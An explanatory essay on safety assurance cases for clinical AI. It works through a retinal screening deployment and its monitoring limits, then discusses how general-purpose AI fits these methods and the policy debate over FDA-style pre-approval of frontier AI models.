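AMLAS covers only the machine learning component. It assumes that someone else has correctly set the safety requirements for the whole system, so an eye clinic's waiting list is outside its scope. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* adds that this kind of argument does not fully address how clinicians and software work together.

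The best medical test of AMLAS used software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards, such as leaving very low blood pressure untreated, and looked for them at 984,269 points in old intensive care records. Clinicians had made a hazardous decision at 21,489 of these points. The original software recommended one at 20,079, and a version retrained with penalties for the hazards recommended one at 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

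That is weak evidence that the method protects patients. The team penalised four hazards during training and then counted the same four in the training data, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Clinicians had also left very low blood pressure untreated in 54% of cases, which suggests that the records omit good reasons for some of these decisions. Two of the paper's authors had helped to write AMLAS.

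**BS 30440** is a British standard for companies that sell healthcare AI. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) describes its 18 criteria, which an outside auditor can check and which cover a product's inception, development, validation, deployment and monitoring. Hospitals can require their suppliers to be certified. Some of these researchers helped to develop the standard, and the paper was written before the standard had been in use, so it could not report whether certified products do better.

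The NHS in England has one standard for makers (DCB0129) and another for organisations that deploy a system (DCB0160). Both require a clinical risk assessment, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in digital safety. A maker can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital has to write its own, covering the risks of using the product there. A hospital that followed DCB0160 properly would have to consider many of the local problems that an authorisation leaves out.

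Most hospitals do not seem to follow the clinical safety standards. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations and got 204 replies. Among the deployed systems with usable data, 17% had both safety cases and 70% had neither. Some hospitals may have had documents that they could not find, which would be a problem in itself. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 systems, so compliance is possible. The study did not compare harm to patients with and without a safety case.

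Enforcement of the standards is weak. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the present duty as one to "have regard to" them, although Oskrochi and colleagues call them a legal requirement. New powers would let future versions bind both hospitals and suppliers. Focus groups for the review wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and found gaps on AI, monitoring and enforcement.

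### A worked case: a retinal screener in twenty clinics

Suppose a group of twenty primary care clinics wants to use an autonomous retinal screener. The clinics screen 1,000 people a month, 50 at each clinic, and 120 of the 1,000 have disease that needs a specialist. The software can't read the images of 5% of patients and is otherwise as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial. The figures for the group are invented.

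The top claim is that the screener, running version 1 of its software, is acceptably safe in these twenty clinics for the next 12 months. The group defines "acceptably safe" to mean that, of every 100 screened people who need a specialist, at least 55 see one within 90 days. Under its present arrangements, 40 do.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Limit | Owner | What stops use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task fit: staff scan only people whom the label covers | Monthly check of scans against patient records | At most 2% outside the label | Medical director | Three such scans at one clinic in a month |
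| Local accuracy: the software finds disease in these clinics | Two months in which experts also read every photograph | Sensitivity of at least 85% before launch | Eye specialist from outside the group | Sensitivity below 80% in any later recheck |
| Care pathway: people with a referral reach a specialist | Agreement for 230 new appointments a month; log of every referral | 70% attend within 90 days | Referral coordinator | The wait for an appointment passes 90 days |
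| Human fallback: people can take over the reading | Contract with a reading service; two drills a year | Takeover within two working days | Operations manager | A failed drill or a lapsed contract |
| Responsibility: someone can pay for a wrong result | Maker's signed promise; insurers' letters | $5 million of cover a year for this group | Group's lawyer | The cover lapses |
| Monitoring: the group would notice a decline | Monthly run of stored photographs; count of unreadable ones | Results within ten days; at most 8% unreadable | Quality manager | Two months without results |
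| Change: no change goes unchecked | Log of software versions and cameras | Two-month recheck after every change | IT manager | A clinic uses a version or camera missing from the log |
| Withdrawal: the group can stop without losing patients | Contract; list of patients by software version | 12 months' notice from the maker; patients contacted within 14 days | Chief executive | The maker stops issuing safety fixes |

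Some of these events stop use at one clinic and others stop it everywhere, and the case has to specify which.

The 85% limit comes from the English screening programme, which expects its human graders to exceed that sensitivity, according to Retinal Physician. A single clinic would struggle to test software against this limit, but twenty clinics together see about 228 people with disease and readable photographs in two months. If the software finds 85% of them, the group can be 95% confident that its true sensitivity is above about 81%. Software as good as IDx-DR would fail this test by chance about one time in six, and the group would then have to repeat the test on new patients.

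**Meeting every sub-claim's limit must also be enough to meet the top claim.** If sensitivity is 81% and 70% of people with a referral attend, about 57 of every 100 people who need a specialist will see one (0.81 × 0.70). People with unreadable photographs do slightly better, because they all get a referral. The result is just above the 55 that the group promised. If the eye service had agreed to only 60% attendance, every sub-claim could have met its limit, but only about 49 would have seen a specialist and the top claim would have failed.

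The remaining defeater is that the patients the software misses might include the most urgent ones, those with proliferative retinopathy. In the English comparison of eight systems, about 1% of visits involved this condition, so the two-month test would include about 20 such people. Even if the software flagged all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. If the group's product was one of the eight, the group can cite the much larger English test. Otherwise the medical director has to decide whether to accept this residual doubt.

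### When a claim fails

Seven months after launch, five clinics replace their cameras. The new camera model goes in the log, and for two months experts re-read every photograph that the software clears at those clinics. Of 57 people with disease and readable photographs, the software flagged 42 and the experts found the other 15. Sensitivity was 74%, below the 80% minimum for continued use. If the software were still as sensitive as IDx-DR, a result below 80% would occur by chance only about 6% of the time.

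1. The eye specialist stops the software at the five clinics, and the reading service takes over their 250 patients a month.
2. The referral coordinator calls back the 15 people. The group also looks for anyone whom staff photographed with a new camera before the re-reading began.
3. The quality manager redoes the sum. At 74% sensitivity and 70% attendance, only 52 of every 100 people who need a specialist would see one, so the top claim is false for these clinics. The group rewrites it to cover the other fifteen, which still have their old cameras.
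4. The lawyer reads the contract again. If the maker accepts liability only for cameras on its list, and the new model isn't on it, the responsibility claim failed on the day the cameras arrived.
5. To restart, the five clinics need a fix from the maker and a new test. They see about 28 people with disease and readable photographs a month, so a test as large as the first would take them eight months. Going back to the old cameras would be quicker.

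The fourth step shows why authors should write assumptions down. Accuracy and responsibility both depended on the clinics using supported cameras, although they looked like separate matters with separate owners.

### The paperwork objection

The NHS figures support an old complaint that people who want to use a system write an assurance case concluding that they may. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of the confirmation bias that can arise when authors set out only to prove a claim. Oskrochi and colleagues mention safety cases that were out of date, copied from other organisations, or barely altered from templates. Safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, and neither NHS standard includes a way to audit the quality of a case.

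The usual remedy is to search for defeaters deliberately. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that every case include a documented search for them, and describes a "countercase", which argues that the top claim is false. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of engineers using defeaters on real systems, but their use is not evidence that the systems became safer.

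Listing defeaters can also become a formality. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably weak ones that the writers of an assurance case include only to dismiss. It proposes that the writers record why they included or dismissed each defeater, what they assumed and how serious the defeater would be if true, so that a reviewer can check their reasoning.

A limit probably protects patients better if the authors can't renegotiate it. The twenty-clinic group chose its 80% limit before anyone had bought a new camera, and gave it to a specialist who doesn't work for the group. The group could also test its monitoring by hiding 20 photographs with known disease among those that the experts re-read. If the experts missed five of them, they would probably be missing real cases too, and the true sensitivity would be lower than reported.

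The objection is correct for many existing assurance cases. A buyer can test a particular case by asking what has been stopped or changed because of it. If nothing has been stopped or changed in three years, either the system is excellent or the limits are too loose.

### What a few failed devices can show

Lessons from Sedasys, TruDi, retinal screening and insulin pumps are based on a handful of products, several of them well known because something went wrong. Suppose that ten of 100 devices fail, and that eight of those ten fitted badly into clinics' routines, as did 72 of the other 90. The rate of poor fit is 80% in both groups, so the comparison gives no evidence that poor fit caused the failures. This comparison is usually missing because successful devices get fewer investigations.

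A few failures can still refute a general claim. Sedasys performed its approved task well and still disappeared from the market, so good performance on the approved task doesn't guarantee that a device will stay in use. We can't infer from this one case how often that happens, or whether a better check of task fit would have saved Sedasys.

The lessons are harder to apply when a failure had commercial causes. Johnson & Johnson dropped Sedasys during a restructuring, and low payments helped to keep retinal screening rare. A safety argument would not have changed either outcome. These cases are better evidence about whether a product will last than about whether it is safe. Whether it lasts matters to patients mainly when they depend on it, as insulin pump users do.

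Larger datasets also have gaps. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the recall study of 950 AI devices left out software updates not labelled as recalls and had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

The eight sub-claims therefore have unequal support. The case for testing local accuracy is strong because independent researchers ran competing products, which weren't chosen for having failed, on the same photographs and got very different results. The case for tracking referrals rests on several small studies. The advice on fallback and withdrawal comes from a few recalls, one company's exit and common sense. A group with little money should pay for the accuracy test and the referral log first.

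### General-purpose AI

A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single intended use, so there is no label to compare with practice and no single accuracy figure to check. An organisation that deploys the model can partly solve this by choosing a use. For example, a hospital can write a case for using it to draft discharge letters, with much the same sub-claims as the retinal group's. But the hospital may not know how the supplier trained the model. Sujan and colleagues write that a company in this position would need an "assurance wrapper" around the model to meet BS 30440, and that the standard does not yet address this.

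The model's developer still has to deal with uses that nobody planned, so its safety case has to start from a possible harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a safety case about misuse for cyberattacks, which includes the claim that monitoring "detects all novel cyber attacks within 1 day". If a developer staged 300 attacks and detected every one, the rule of three would support a detection rate of about 99%, and only for attacks like those it staged. That limit matters more here than in retinal screening, where next year's patients will mostly have the same disease as this year's, because an attacker can look for whatever the tests missed.

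Responsibility, monitoring, change and human fallback carry over more easily to general-purpose AI because they concern what organisations do. Withdrawal depends on how the model is distributed. The company can switch off a model it hosts but can't recall one that people have downloaded.

### Should frontier AI need approval before release?

Some people want governments to approve frontier models, the most advanced AI models, before companies release them. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in October 2026. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* argues that such a system would make companies responsible for vetting their products adequately. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval lawful and workable in the United States, and would have developers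 make a safety case before development begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a gradual approach in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and might eventually need permission.

Castro (2026) makes four main objections to pre-approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He argues that models are information products, more like publications than drugs; that reviews take too long, citing five to nine years for new aircraft; that officials would use approval for political ends; and that people could still download foreign models.

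The comparison with publishing is not convincing. Retinal software also produces only information, and FDA reviews it because people act on the result. Aircraft are also an extreme example of delay, since FDA usually decides on a 510(k) application within 90 days. The point about foreign models is harder to answer. Medical regulators get help from insurers, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes as a de facto regulator of unapproved products, but nobody plays that role for a model downloaded from abroad.

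Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs and devices because the regulator can identify the product and the company, knows roughly which harms to look for, and can see that testing has taken place. Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms, and many parties develop and adapt a model. But in favour of approval, they observe that a drug company behaves well because it will need the regulator's consent for its next product. AI companies release models often, so a regulator might have even more leverage over them.

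Other critics would regulate the companies that make AI models rather than the models themselves. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that models change too quickly to be a useful unit of regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could agree on a body like FINRA, through which US brokerage firms largely police themselves.

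Governments can intervene against AI models even without a formal approval system. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes how White House export controls led Anthropic to shut down its Claude Fable model for weeks, without a public standard for what had made it dangerous. Londoño opposes FDA-style approval but concedes that it would at least bring due process, published reasons and a right of appeal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September 2026 would write the power to block unsafe models into law and would impose a duty of care on AI companies.

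The medical cases support requiring approval because it makes companies produce evidence they might not otherwise collect, but they give little reason to think approval would be enough. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) criticizes FDA's device review as "heavily front-loaded". A licensing process for frontier AI that ended at release would have the same weakness, and the regulator would know much less than FDA does about how people would use the product. Congress could instead create an expiring licence, like the one suggested for medical devices, and require the company to report what it finds through monitoring.
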